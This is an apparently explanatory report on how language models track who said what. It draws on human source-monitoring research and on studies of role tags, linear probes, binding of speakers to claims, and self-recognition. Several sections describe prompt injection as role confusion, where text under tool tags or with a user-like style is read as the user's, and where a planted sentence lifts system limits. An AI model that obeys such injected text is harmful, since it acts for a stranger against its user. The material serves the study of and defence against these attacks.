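# How well language models keep track of who said what and where a claim came from

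## How people keep track of sources, and what counts as a source for a language model

Source monitoring means working out where a remembered or stated piece of information came from. Psychologists developed the idea to explain, among other things, why people can remember a remark correctly but be wrong about who made it. The same question now arises for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models work with text from users, documents, other software and their own earlier replies, and they also draw on what they learned in training. If a model mixes up these sources, its answer can mislead even when every fact in it is right. An assistant may report that a customer agreed to a price that only the assistant had proposed, or follow an instruction that a stranger wrote on a web page as though it came from the user.

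Research on people supplies most of the vocabulary for such errors, and also the methods for measuring them.

### Memories without labels

In 1981 the psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye asked how people distinguish memories of things they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined. They called this ability reality monitoring. In 1993 Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay made it part of a wider theory, the source monitoring framework, which covers the origins of memories in general.

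Its central claim is that a memory carries no label naming its source, so people infer the source from what the memory is like. Johnson and Mitchell, in the encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, describe the typical differences. A memory of something seen or heard tends to have more detail about sights, sounds, places and times, while a memory of something imagined has less of that detail and more traces of the mental effort that went into producing it. If someone remembers hearing a news story but remembers no pictures, it probably came from the radio and not from television. But the two kinds of memory overlap, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. On this view, the same process that usually identifies the right source also produces the errors.

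*Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) describes one of Johnson's own experiments, which tested this fairly directly. People heard a speaker say some words and imagined others. Those who imagined the words in the speaker's voice were more likely to claim later that they had really heard them than those who imagined them in their own voice. Both groups had produced the imagined words in their own heads, so their judgements differed because of the quality of the memory, not its source.

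People make most of these judgements quickly and without noticing. They can also check more slowly, by looking for further evidence and reasoning about it. Someone with a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party may recall that Frank was out of town that week, and reject the memory. In an example from *Memory of Fictional Information* (2023), a reader works out that a piece of information came from fiction by remembering the armchair where they read the novel. According to Johnson and Mitchell, people tend to check in this slower way when a mistake would have serious consequences. People make more errors when their attention is divided, when they are short of time, or when they apply a lax standard. They also make more errors when the sources resemble each other, which is the factor most relevant to this report.

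### The kinds of error

Psychologists divide source monitoring into types by what a person has to tell apart. External source monitoring is distinguishing between two outside sources. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory* (Mitchell and MacPherson, 2017) gives the example of deciding whether Chris or Alex told a joke. A person who retells the joke correctly but credits the wrong friend has made a speaker misattribution.

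Internal source monitoring means telling apart two things one produced oneself, such as a thought and an action or a spoken sentence. An example is remembering whether one turned off the stove or only thought about doing it. Reality monitoring means telling apart something one produced oneself and something from outside, as when one wonders whether one saw a video of a news event or only pictured it. A classic laboratory result from 1959 is another example. People who heard a list that included "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" often recalled hearing "needle", which was not on the list, presumably because the word had occurred to them while they listened.

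Source amnesia is knowing a fact without knowing where one learned it. Most adults have it for most of what they know; someone may be sure that an octopus has three hearts but have no idea whether they learned it from a teacher, a book or a quiz show. Cryptomnesia is reproducing someone else's words or idea while believing they are one's own, as when a person proposes at a meeting what a colleague suggested to them a month before. In a 1989 experiment by Brown and Murphy, people took turns naming members of a category, such as kinds of bird, and later tried to add new ones and to recall which ones they had named. They repeated or claimed someone else's answer between 3% and 9% of the time.

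Reality monitoring errors also usually run in one direction, with people mistaking what they imagined for what they perceived. Garrison and colleagues showed 45 young adults familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for participants to supply. Afterwards, participants saw or heard the first word of each pair and answered whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never met the pair. They recognised the pairs they had completed themselves more often than the pairs they had been given (89.8% against 82.8%), but they were more likely to mistake an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. One explanation is that people expect to remember the effort of producing something, so when they don't remember any, they conclude that it came from outside.

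The same experiment shows that similar sources are harder to tell apart. Participants had more trouble recognising a word as their own when they heard the pairs through headphones than when they read them on a screen. That fits the framework, because a word said silently to oneself is more like a heard word than a printed one.

### Remembering what one made with an AI

A recent experiment puts people in a situation much like a language model's, in which their own text is mixed with someone else's. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people think up solutions to everyday problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each participant produced 40 ideas of a few words and then wrote one sentence elaborating on each. They had a chatbot's help with half the ideas and half the sentences, and worked alone on the rest. About a week later they saw the 40 sentences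 again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support.

| How the participant had worked | Idea's source named correctly | Sentence's source named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Idea alone, sentence alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| Idea with AI, sentence alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
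| Idea alone, sentence with AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| Idea with AI, sentence with AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

These figures are estimates from a statistical model fitted to the answers. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the participant had written the sentence, people correctly identified the source of the idea only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. They mostly claimed the idea as their own.

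Forgetting alone would not push anyone below 50%. The test did not show the ideas again, so participants probably judged where an idea came from by the sentence in front of them, and a sentence in their own style suggested that the idea was theirs too. When asked, 58.2% of participants mentioned style, such as tone, grammar or length, as something that could reveal the source. The result therefore probably reflects reliance on a misleading cue as much as poor memory. The procedure was also somewhat artificial, because participants with AI support had to paste the chatbot's text and could only delete from it.

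People overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. In the two mixed conditions, their confidence about an idea's source did not predict whether they were right.

### How researchers score source memory

A test of source memory has to measure separately whether a person recognises an item and whether they know where it came from. When experimenters in the 1990s made people answer at set times, participants could tell old items from new ones earlier than they could tell seen items from imagined ones, so judging the source seems to need more information, or a different kind. Garrison and colleagues therefore counted source judgements only for items that a participant had correctly recognised as old.

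That leaves the problem of bias. Someone who answers "mine" to nearly everything will get nearly all their own items right without telling anything apart. Signal detection theory, a standard method in the study of perception, separates the two. It assumes that each item evokes some amount of evidence for "mine", that the amounts for one's own items and for other people's form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and that the person says "mine" whenever the evidence passes some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between them. Both follow from two proportions:

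d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of the person's own items that they call "mine", and F is the share of other people's items that they call "mine". The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies (50% gives 0, and about 84% gives 1).

Suppose someone says "mine" to 80% of their own items and 30% of other people's. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.30) is −0.52, so d′ is about 1.37 and c is −0.16, a slight lean towards "mine". A second person is much more reluctant to claim anything, and says "mine" to 38% of their own items and 5% of other people's. Their d′ is 1.34, so they can tell the two sources apart about as well as the first person, even though they correctly claim far fewer of their own items. Their c is higher, at 0.98, because they need more evidence before they say "mine".

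The opposite case matters more for reading results about language models. On a test with 100 items of each kind, someone who answers "outside" every time scores 100% on other people's items, 0% on their own, and 50% overall. Taken alone, the 100% looks like a perfect memory for what others said. H and F are both zero, and since z(0) is infinite, researchers usually add a small correction to each count before calculating. With that correction, d′ is zero and c is about 2.6, so the 100% is entirely due to bias. This case is realistic, since in a word-pair test in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026), one model got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs.

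Zindulka and colleagues used another method for the same purpose, a statistical model that separates remembering from guessing. They estimated that participants who recognised an item truly remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time, and the source of the sentence 62% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and for ideas they guessed "AI" 43% of the time. On these figures, a plain accuracy score would be 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.57, or about 74%, for a participant's own ideas, and 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.43, or about 65%, for AI-assisted ideas. Both scores are well above the 39% of answers that come from real memory of the source. The estimates are averages over very different items, and the model did not fully capture how answers varied from item to item.

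### What a language model works with

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is the single sequence of all the tokens available to it when it writes the next one. This sequence may hold a company's instructions, a week of conversation, a long contract and the results of a web search, one after another.

Training adjusts a language model's weights, billions of numbers that store what the model has learned and normally stay fixed afterwards. To continue a text, the model passes the context through a stack of layers. It represents each token by a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers that each layer revises using the tokens that came earlier. From the last token's hidden state, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one and adds it to the end of the context, and the process repeats,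 so the model's reply becomes part of the context it processes.

Because the context is one sequence, it needs role tags to mark whether each stretch of text comes from the system (the instructions of whoever runs the service), the user, a tool or the model itself. A tool is another program that the model can call, such as a search engine or a booking service. The harness is the software that assembles the context, inserts the tags and carries out the model's actions. Role tags are tokens in the sequence too, so the model has to learn what they mean during training, as it does with words.

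Researchers can look for traces of the source inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from the hidden states. They collect hidden states from, for example, user text and tool text, and fit a set of weights so that the weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state is high for user text and low for tool text. Then they test the probe on new text. If it succeeds, the hidden states carry information about the source in an easily readable form. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it writes.

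### The sources in one short exchange

In a hypothetical example, two colleagues, Priya and Tom, share an assistant while they plan a workshop in Lisbon. The system instructions require prices in euros. Priya writes that the hall holds 80 people and attaches the venue's brochure, which lists 120 seats. Tom writes that the budget is €4,000. The model calls a booking tool, which returns a price of €4,600 for 13 June. Before replying, the model writes private reasoning, as many current models do, in which it estimates catering at €15 a head. In its reply, the model suggests taking two smaller rooms, mentions that 13 June is a public holiday in Lisbon, and offers a slogan for the invitation that nearly copies a published one.

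| Information | Where it came from | An error it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in euros | System instructions | Telling Priya that she asked for euros (external source monitoring) |
| 80 people | Priya | Crediting Tom with the figure (speaker misattribution) |
| €4,000 | Tom | Reporting it as the price the venue quoted (external source monitoring) |
| 120 seats | Brochure | Writing that Priya counted 120 seats (external source monitoring) |
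| €4,600 | Booking tool | Citing the brochure for it (external source monitoring) |
| Two smaller rooms | The model's own reply | Writing later "since you asked for two rooms" (reality monitoring) |
| €15 a head | The model's private reasoning | Writing "as I mentioned", though nobody saw it (internal source monitoring) |
| Public holiday on 13 June | Training | Stating it with no idea of its origin (source amnesia), or crediting the brochure |
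| The slogan | Training | Presenting it as newly written (cryptomnesia) |

The human names describe the outward shape of an error and imply nothing about what, if anything, it is like to be the model.

Even this short exchange has more sources than role tags. In a typical harness, the messages from Priya and Tom both arrive under the user tag, and so does the brochure, because Priya attached it. The tag records the channel through which text arrived, which may not show who wrote it. The model has to tell Priya and Tom apart by their names, if the harness includes them, or by what they say. The hall may hold 80 at tables and 120 in rows, or one figure may be out of date, but a model that has lost track of where each figure came from can't ask the right person about it.

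### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A person asked who said something yesterday has to rely on a partial and partly rebuilt memory. A language model asked about its context still has the exact words, in order and with role tags around them, and can in effect reread them as often as it needs to. Many questions that test memory in people therefore test something closer to reading in a model. In the simplest version of the experiment by Ranjan and colleagues, for example, the word in question was still in the context, so the model could just look it up. The framework's starting point, that memories come without labels, does not hold for information in the model's context.

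It holds much better for what the model learned in training. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that they predict the text better, and each change blends with those from an enormous number of other passages. Usually nothing records which page a fact came from, or when. But texts often name their own source, so a model trained on many texts that quote a line of Shakespeare alongside his name can give the author. The model has learned the authorship as one more fact and has no record of the occasion on which it read the line, whereas a person may remember reading it in a particular classroom. Researchers call information that a model takes from its context contextual knowledge, and information stored in its weights parametric knowledge. A model's replies draw on both, often within a single sentence.

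Unlike language models, people can also partly recognise their own words by the effort it took to produce them. In a standard language model, a token that the model has just written leads to the same hidden states, apart from rounding, as the same token pasted in by someone else after identical text, so writing a token leaves no extra trace. The model does have a measure of how likely it would have been to write those words, which is a clue of the kind the framework describes, good on average but sometimes wrong.

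A model's source errors may look like human ones but have different causes. One explanation is that models guess the source of a passage largely from its style, so they mistake text that sounds like a user for text from a user. Another is that the hidden states encode the source, but this information does not always affect what the model writes. A third is that the harness can drop, merge or mislabel sources before the text reaches the model.

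## The view that models guess the source from how text sounds

On this view, a language model infers who wrote a passage from the passage's characteristics, much as people do according to the source monitoring framework. Role tags are a weak clue, and writing style, position in the context and plain statements of who is speaking are stronger ones. The clues usually agree, so the model usually gets the source right. It makes mistakes when text arrives through one channel but sounds as if it belongs to another.

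The main evidence comes from *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). In a later write-up, Ye and colleagues compare the model to someone who judges a stranger's profession by their clothes and manner of speaking, without asking for ID.

Training might produce this habit because tag and style nearly always go together in the conversations that models learn from, so a model that has learned to use only the style will predict the text almost as well as one that has learned to use the tag. A tag is also just a few tokens at the start of a passage that may run for pages, while the style is there throughout. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) add in *The Illusion of Role Separation* that text with role tags makes up little of a model's early training, so the model probably has only weak mechanisms for using the tags.

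### Reading the role from hidden states

A linear probe trained on ordinary conversations could not test this idea, because user text both carries a user tag and sounds like a user, and the probe might learn either. Ye and colleagues instead trained their probes on text that doesn't sound like any particular role. They took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of each, each inside a different role tag (system, user, private reasoning, assistant reply or tool). The words in the five copies are identical, so any consistent difference between their hidden states must come from the tags. When a tag format pushed the text further along in the context, the researchers added random filler to the other copies to even out the positions.

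They then trained a probe at each layer on the hidden states of the words themselves, leaving out the tag tokens. For a hidden state h, the probe gives each role r a probability:

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

In this formula, w_r · h is the probe's weighted sum for role r, and b_r is a constant. The denominator adds up the same expression for every role, so that the probabilities sum to 1. If a token scores 85% for "reasoning", its hidden state is, by the probe's measure, similar to that of a token inside reasoning tags. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it identified the tags accurately on new web text and also identified the correct roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

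Next they applied the probe to a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download and inspect. With the correct tags in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% for "reasoning" on average, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's replies. The reasoning still scored 83% when the researchers removed every tag, although the probe had learned only what tags do to hidden states and its readings should have collapsed. When they finally put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning scored 85% for "reasoning" and 2% for "user".

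A larger test used 200 conversations and four open-weight models. This time the researchers moved everything into tool tags and examined what happened to the text users had written.

| Model | Read as "user" under user tags | Read as "user" under tool tags | Read as "tool" under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
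| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tags lowered the "user" reading by 3 to 12 percentage points, but never came close to overriding the style. If tags alone determined the reading, the middle column would be close to zero. Text in the style of the model's own replies was even harder to relabel, and read as 85% to 98% "assistant" under tool tags.

### Position and plain statements

System text has no style as recognisable as a user's questions, but it normally comes first. To test whether gpt-oss-20b identifies system text by its position, Ye and colleagues stripped the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message about 100 tokens in. Their probe scored the untagged text at the very start as nearly 100% "system", regardless of its content. The score fell steadily with distance from the start, and the real system message scored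 only about 5%. Position was the same under every tag in the probe's training data, so the link between position and "system" must come from the model. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why the end of a long system message has less influence on a model's behaviour. They tested position only on this model, and companies train their models on system messages in different ways.

Stating who wrote a text also changes the probe readings. The researchers put one fixed passage into web pages with 212 different framings. Framings that attributed the passage to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the 5% with the highest "user" readings. Models also obey text more often when probes show that they have misread its role. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) found the same pattern, though weaker, in two other open-weight models.

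### What models do when the clues disagree

Behavioural tests provide a separate check because they need no access to hidden states. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes an architecture meant to mark sources more strongly, describes a standard test built on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The tester adds an unrelated instruction to either the instruction section or the data section of the prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the added instruction when it is in the instruction section but not when it is in the data section.

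Good scores on tests of this sort can mislead. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a system message that limited what it could advise on, then added a sentence cancelling those limits, either in the user's message or in the system message itself. A model that attends to roles should keep refusing when the sentence comes from the user and comply when it comes from the system. Before training meant to make it respect roles, GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system. After the training, it refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. The training had made it more resistant to that kind of sentence but less sensitive to who had written it.

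The same researchers then trained Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to treat system text as instructions and user text as material to work on. When they swapped the two texts, its output hardly changed, so it had apparently learned to identify instructions by the kind of task. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model switched to another shortcut, treating whatever came first as the instruction. In a password-checking test, it was right every time when the key instruction opened the system message, but its accuracy fell below 50% when a few general sentences such as "You are an AI assistant" came first. Changing only the numbers that encode each token's position also made the model follow the instruction less reliably.

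Position still matters a great deal in newer models, but in a more complicated way. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models conflicting instructions, such as to write field names in two different formats. They kept the wording fixed and varied how each instruction arrived. Counting thinking on and thinking off separately, they tested 26 set-ups. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the instructions came in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and in 16 of the 26 set-ups they followed the later one more often.

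This is hard to reconcile with the probes' result on position. If models simply mistook early text for system text and gave it more authority as a result, the earlier message should win too. Order must also affect the outcome in some other way, perhaps because models favour the latest request in a conversation.

Laddha and colleagues also compared tags with labels directly. They labelled an operator's policy in its text and put it first in the conversation, either as a real system message or as a user message. In tasks about choosing a tool or a place to write a file, models followed the policy less often when it was a real system message in all 26 set-ups, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The system tag therefore seems to have weakened the policy in these tasks. The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank messages by role, mostly followed the operator's policy when it came first, while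 the Qwen models mostly didn't. *Control Illusion* (2025) had already found that separating system and user messages does not reliably establish which takes priority, even in simple conflicts about the language or length of a reply.

None of this proves that a model is mistaken about who wrote what, since it may correctly identify a line as coming from the system and follow the user anyway. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) makes the related point that no message is inherently an instruction or data. The same email, returned by the same tool, can be text to summarise in one conversation and imply a task in another. A test that counts obedience therefore conflates identifying where text came from with deciding what to do about it.

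*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) avoids the problem by testing models with remarks that aren't instructions. A user asks for an edit, pastes in some text, and types a stray remark on the line below. The researchers check whether the remark turns up in the edited text. One model rewrote "I barely slept last night" as a sentence about a sleepless night and put it in the middle of a technical question. All 20 models made this mistake, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%, and a blank line before the remark didn't significantly help any of them.

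| Model | Casual remark | Remark that fits the pasted text | Casual remark, with markers around the pasted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.0% | 56.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 32.0% | 65.3% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.3% | 64.3% | 3.0% |

The middle column matches what the style view predicts. Of the 20 models, 19 absorbed a remark more often when it fit the surrounding text, such as a code comment typed below some code, than when it didn't, significantly so in 17. The test doesn't isolate style, because the fitting remarks also said different things, and a human editor might well keep a code comment that sits under code. In a related pattern, models that take speech as input rely more on what a speaker says than on how the voice sounds.

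The table's last column is evidence against the strong form of the view. Explicit markers around the pasted text significantly reduced errors in 19 of 20 models. When the researchers also told the models to leave out anything beyond the markers, errors fell to zero in all three models in the table. These models can evidently keep to a boundary once someone marks it and explains it. A defender of the view could answer that the markers are ordinary words in the user's message, so they belong with plain statements of authorship rather than with role tags. That seems fair, but it leaves a weaker claim, that models rely on style mainly when nothing clearer is available.

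### How people use stereotypes to guess a source

Psychologists have worked out when people do something similar. *Manipulating belief partially remedies the metamemory expectancy illusion in schema-based source monitoring* gives the example of a Republican politician in the United States, whom most people would expect to argue for low corporate taxes but not to oppose the right to bear arms. In the usual experiment, some statements come from an expected source and others from an unexpected one, and participants later try to remember which source each statement came from.

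Bayen and colleagues found evidence that stereotypes influence people's guesses when they don't remember a source, but apparently don't distort their memory of it, according to a review of the research in *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?*. People also guess from what they have just experienced. If most statements of some kind came from one speaker, they guess that speaker in about the same proportion.

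The conclusion depends on the kind of statistical model that Zindulka and colleagues used to separate remembering from guessing. *Trustworthy Tricksters*, a study of how people remember who cheated, sets out such a model. In a simplified version, d is the chance of remembering the source of a recognised statement, and g is the chance that a guess falls on source A:

P(answer "A" when the source was A) = d + (1 − d)g

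P(answer "A" when the source was B) = (1 − d)g

Subtracting the second line from the first gives d. A stereotype that links a statement to A raises g but doesn't change d.

The same subtraction can be tried on the probe readings for user-style text, with user tags as source A and tool tags as source B. Across the four models, d is between 0.03 and 0.12, and g is between 0.82 and nearly 1. The comparison with people is loose, because a probe reading is not an answer to a question. On neutral web text, the probes identify the tags accurately, so d would be high there. A strong style therefore seems to lower d as well as raise g, as if a person who remembered who spoke forgot on hearing something typical of someone else. Either models differ from people here, or the probes miss information that the models have kept.

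### Does the probe show what the model goes by?

The evidence from probes covers four open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so it doesn't show how the largest current models represent roles. The results for reasoning-style text under different tags come from one conversation with one model, gpt-oss-20b, which Ye and colleagues say separates its roles unusually well. In every model they tried, user and assistant text lay in clearly different directions, but reasoning text often had no clearly separate direction.

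The method also assumes that roles lie along straight-line directions in the space of hidden states, which could make the tags look weaker than they are. In a toy example, a hidden state has just two numbers. A user tag adds 1 to both, and a tool tag subtracts 1 from both. A probe trained on neutral text might add the two numbers and classify the text as "user" if the total is positive. If user-like style adds 5 to the second number only, user-style text inside tool tags gives −1 and 4. The total is 3, so the probe classifies the text as "user". Yet the first number is still the −1 set by the tool tag, and the rest of the model could be using it. The experiments therefore show that the probe's directions respond to more than the tags, but the model could still keep a clean record of the tag somewhere else.

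Ye and colleagues answer that the probes must be picking up something real, because tags, style and plain statements all move the same readings, and the readings predict what the model does. They tested this in one experiment, using 160 prompts with ordinary conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction. The balance between "system" and "user" readings predicted which instruction the model would follow with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting tokens scored 0.59. The link is real but moderate, and prediction alone doesn't show that the model acts on what the probes measure.

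Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, reproduced the main pattern in gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. Mogford then changed the model's hidden states directly, leaving the text alone, to see whether its behavior would change. Pushing the hidden states along the probe's "reasoning" direction changed the probe's reading but hardly changed what the model did. The probe may therefore predict the model's behavior without measuring its cause, but the method was too weak to show whether this is so, because pushing along a direction chosen specifically to change the model's decision also had very little effect.

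A stronger method replaced the hidden states of a whole passage with those from a reworded version. This cut compliance from 75% to 25% on 16 prompts, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford was left with only two hints that the probe's reading may accompany compliance without causing it. About 95% of the difference between the original and reworded passages lay outside the directions the probe uses, and among passages in the same style, the reading no longer predicted compliance.

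One of the original authors replied that this largely matched their experience. The author wrote that the probe's directions are a downstream measurement of the role, and that the team's early successes at steering with them had not held up. The causal claim rests on a different argument, similar to the instrumental variables method economists use when they can't run the experiment they want. The researchers kept a passage fixed and varied only the framing that indicated whose it was. The "user" reading and the model's compliance rose together. Compliance can't have caused the reading, because the reading came first, and the author argues that any hidden third factor would have to be so much like a role that it would amount to one.

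The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the framing affects compliance only by changing who the model thinks the text came from. A framing that names the user might also make the passage look more like a request, or more relevant to the task, without the model mistaking its origin. Ye and colleagues found that the reading still predicted compliance after they controlled for which role a framing named, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out. The author agreed that the evidence from changes of style is harder to interpret, because rewording a passage alters many things at once.

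### What would refute the view

The most direct test would be to train a second probe on text that sounds like a user and appears under both user and tool tags. If the probe could reliably identify the tag in cases where a model treats tool text as the user's, the model would represent the source internally, and the strong form of the view would be false. In the toy example, this probe would easily find the first number.

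Ye and colleagues write that the leading closed models now mostly resist text that imitates their reasoning. They think these models have learned to distrust text that sounds suspicious but still don't perceive roles correctly. If so, such a model should sometimes doubt its own reasoning when that reasoning sounds odd. A model that went by the tags would trust its own reasoning regardless of style and ignore even a good imitation. If a model did this across many styles, including unfamiliar ones, that would refute the view for that model.

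Some evidence already points that way. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked inside a model for signs that it had detected a conflict between instructions. These signs were stronger for conflicts between system and user instructions than for conflicts involving social cues, such as an appeal to authority. Yet the model resolved only the social conflicts consistently, which is hard to explain if it had never noticed the tags.

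## The view that models register the source but do not always use it

Zeng's finding fits a second explanation, which is that a model's hidden states contain the information about where text came from, and errors happen when the model writes without using it. People make similar mistakes. Someone can have an email open with the sender's name at the top and still reply as if a different colleague had written it.

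The case for this view starts from a more general pattern, in which a model's hidden states contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) tested models on finding one item in a long context. Probes could read the item's location from the hidden states almost perfectly at some layer, even when the model answered wrongly or replied that the item wasn't there. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reviews later results of this kind, including a finding by Orgad and colleagues that models can carry internal signs of an error while stating the wrong answer. Other probes can detect whether an answer came from the context or from training. If information about speakers behaves similarly, a model could credit Tom with Priya's remark while its hidden states still tie the remark to Priya.

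### How a model ties a claim to a speaker

Suppose a transcript reads "Priya said the hall holds 80 people. Tom said it holds 120." The pairing of speakers and numbers exists only in this text, so the model can't have learned it in training and has to work it out from the context. The idea of binding identifiers, which explains how it might do so, comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract mark and adds it to the hidden states of both members:

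state at "Priya" = [Priya] + s₁, and state at "80" = [80] + c₁

state at "Tom" = [Tom] + s₂, and state at "120" = [120] + c₂

The brackets stand for the numbers that encode the word itself. The vectors s₁ and c₁ make up the first identifier, and s₂ and c₂ the second. When someone asks what Tom said, the model retrieves 120, the claim whose identifier matches Tom's.

This can be tested by adding c₂ − c₁ to the state at "80" and subtracting it from the state at "120". The hidden states would still encode both names and both numbers, but 80 would now carry Tom's identifier, so the model should wrongly answer that Tom said 80.

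Feng and Steinhardt ran this test with sentences about where people live, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They used LLaMA-30B, an early open-weight model from Meta, and estimated the difference between the identifiers by averaging over 500 texts. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the text.

| Change to the hidden states | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
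|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Identifiers swapped between the places | 0% | 3% |
| Identifiers swapped between the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both swaps at once | 97% | 99% |

A confused model would have scored about 50%, so scores near zero mean that the model gave the other person's answer almost every time. The second swap undid the first. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The swaps worked more reliably in larger models, though the model used a different method in one question-answering task.

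Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) later traced the lookup itself in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B short stories. In one, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee". The researchers then copied the hidden state at the last token of a second prompt, whose story has Carla going first and pouring tea, into the model's run on the first story.

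The result depended on the layer. Copying the state after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so by then the state held the word itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The state at those layers apparently represented something like "the drink mentioned first", which in the original story was Bob's beer. The model seems to answer in two steps: it first works out which position in the story belongs to Carla, then fetches the word at that position. A mistake in the first step would make the model repeat someone else's claim word for word.

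### Where binding weakens

Both of these experiments used two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested up to 20 pairs in nine open-weight models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found that lookup by position becomes unreliable as the list grows. It still works well for the first and last pairs, but in the middle of a list of 20 it accounted for only about 20% of one small model's answers. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring pairs.

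Models make up for this with two other methods. In what the researchers call the lexical mechanism, a model answers "What did Tom say?" by looking for the pair that contains Tom. "Who said 120?" is harder, because a model processes text from left to right and computed its hidden state at "Tom" before "120" appeared. In the reflexive mechanism, as the researchers call it, the state at "120" therefore holds a pointer back to "Tom". Transcripts usually put the speaker's name before the words, so questions about who said something probably depend on this pointer more than questions about what someone said.

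To measure the three methods separately, Gur-Arieh and colleagues altered hidden states so that each method pointed to a different pair. They then fitted a formula for how strongly the model favours the answer from pair i:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ_p²) + w_L · [i = l] + w_R · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the pairs that the positional, lexical and reflexive methods point to, and the w's are weights. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve centred on pair p, and its width σ_p is greatest for pairs in the middle. The formula's predictions scored 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely they matched the behaviour of one small model. A version that used exact position alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than assuming every pair is equally likely.

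In ordinary use, all three methods point to the same pair, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models answer consistently when the methods agree. A model therefore won't necessarily fail on a meeting with 20 speakers because of the blur, but it has less margin for error. Long stretches of other text reduce that margin further. With about 10,000 tokens of filler spread between the pairs, the lexical signal weakened, and the positional signal nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first pair.

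As the list grew, probes had more trouble reading a middle pair's position from the hidden states, which suggests that the model's record of the position fades. This is some evidence against the view that models register the source but fail to use it, because errors that arise this way would be failures to register the source clearly.

None of these text experiments used speakers making claims, but a study of video did. In *Who Says What*, Jung, Jang and Chung (2026) showed small audio-visual models four cartoon animals, each saying the name of a country. The models tracked each utterance by its timing and each animal by its position on screen, but they often failed to match the two. Inserting the correct match into the hidden states improved accuracy, while correcting the step before it made little difference. In these failures, the models had registered the utterances and the animals but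 not which animal had said what. Matching a voice to a face is harder than reading a name in a transcript, so the result may not apply to text.

### More certain about its own words

The view must also account for reality monitoring, which here means telling whether the model itself wrote a passage. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It measures entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next token and rises as the probability is spread over more tokens.

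Five open-weight models answered the same 20 general questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then processed all five sets of answers as if they were its own replies. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, even when the researchers told all five to write as a pirate or a scientist.

The effect grew with model size, from essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters to a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural) at about 70 billion. Less careful comparisons show much larger differences. Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text, but those texts also differ in format and content.

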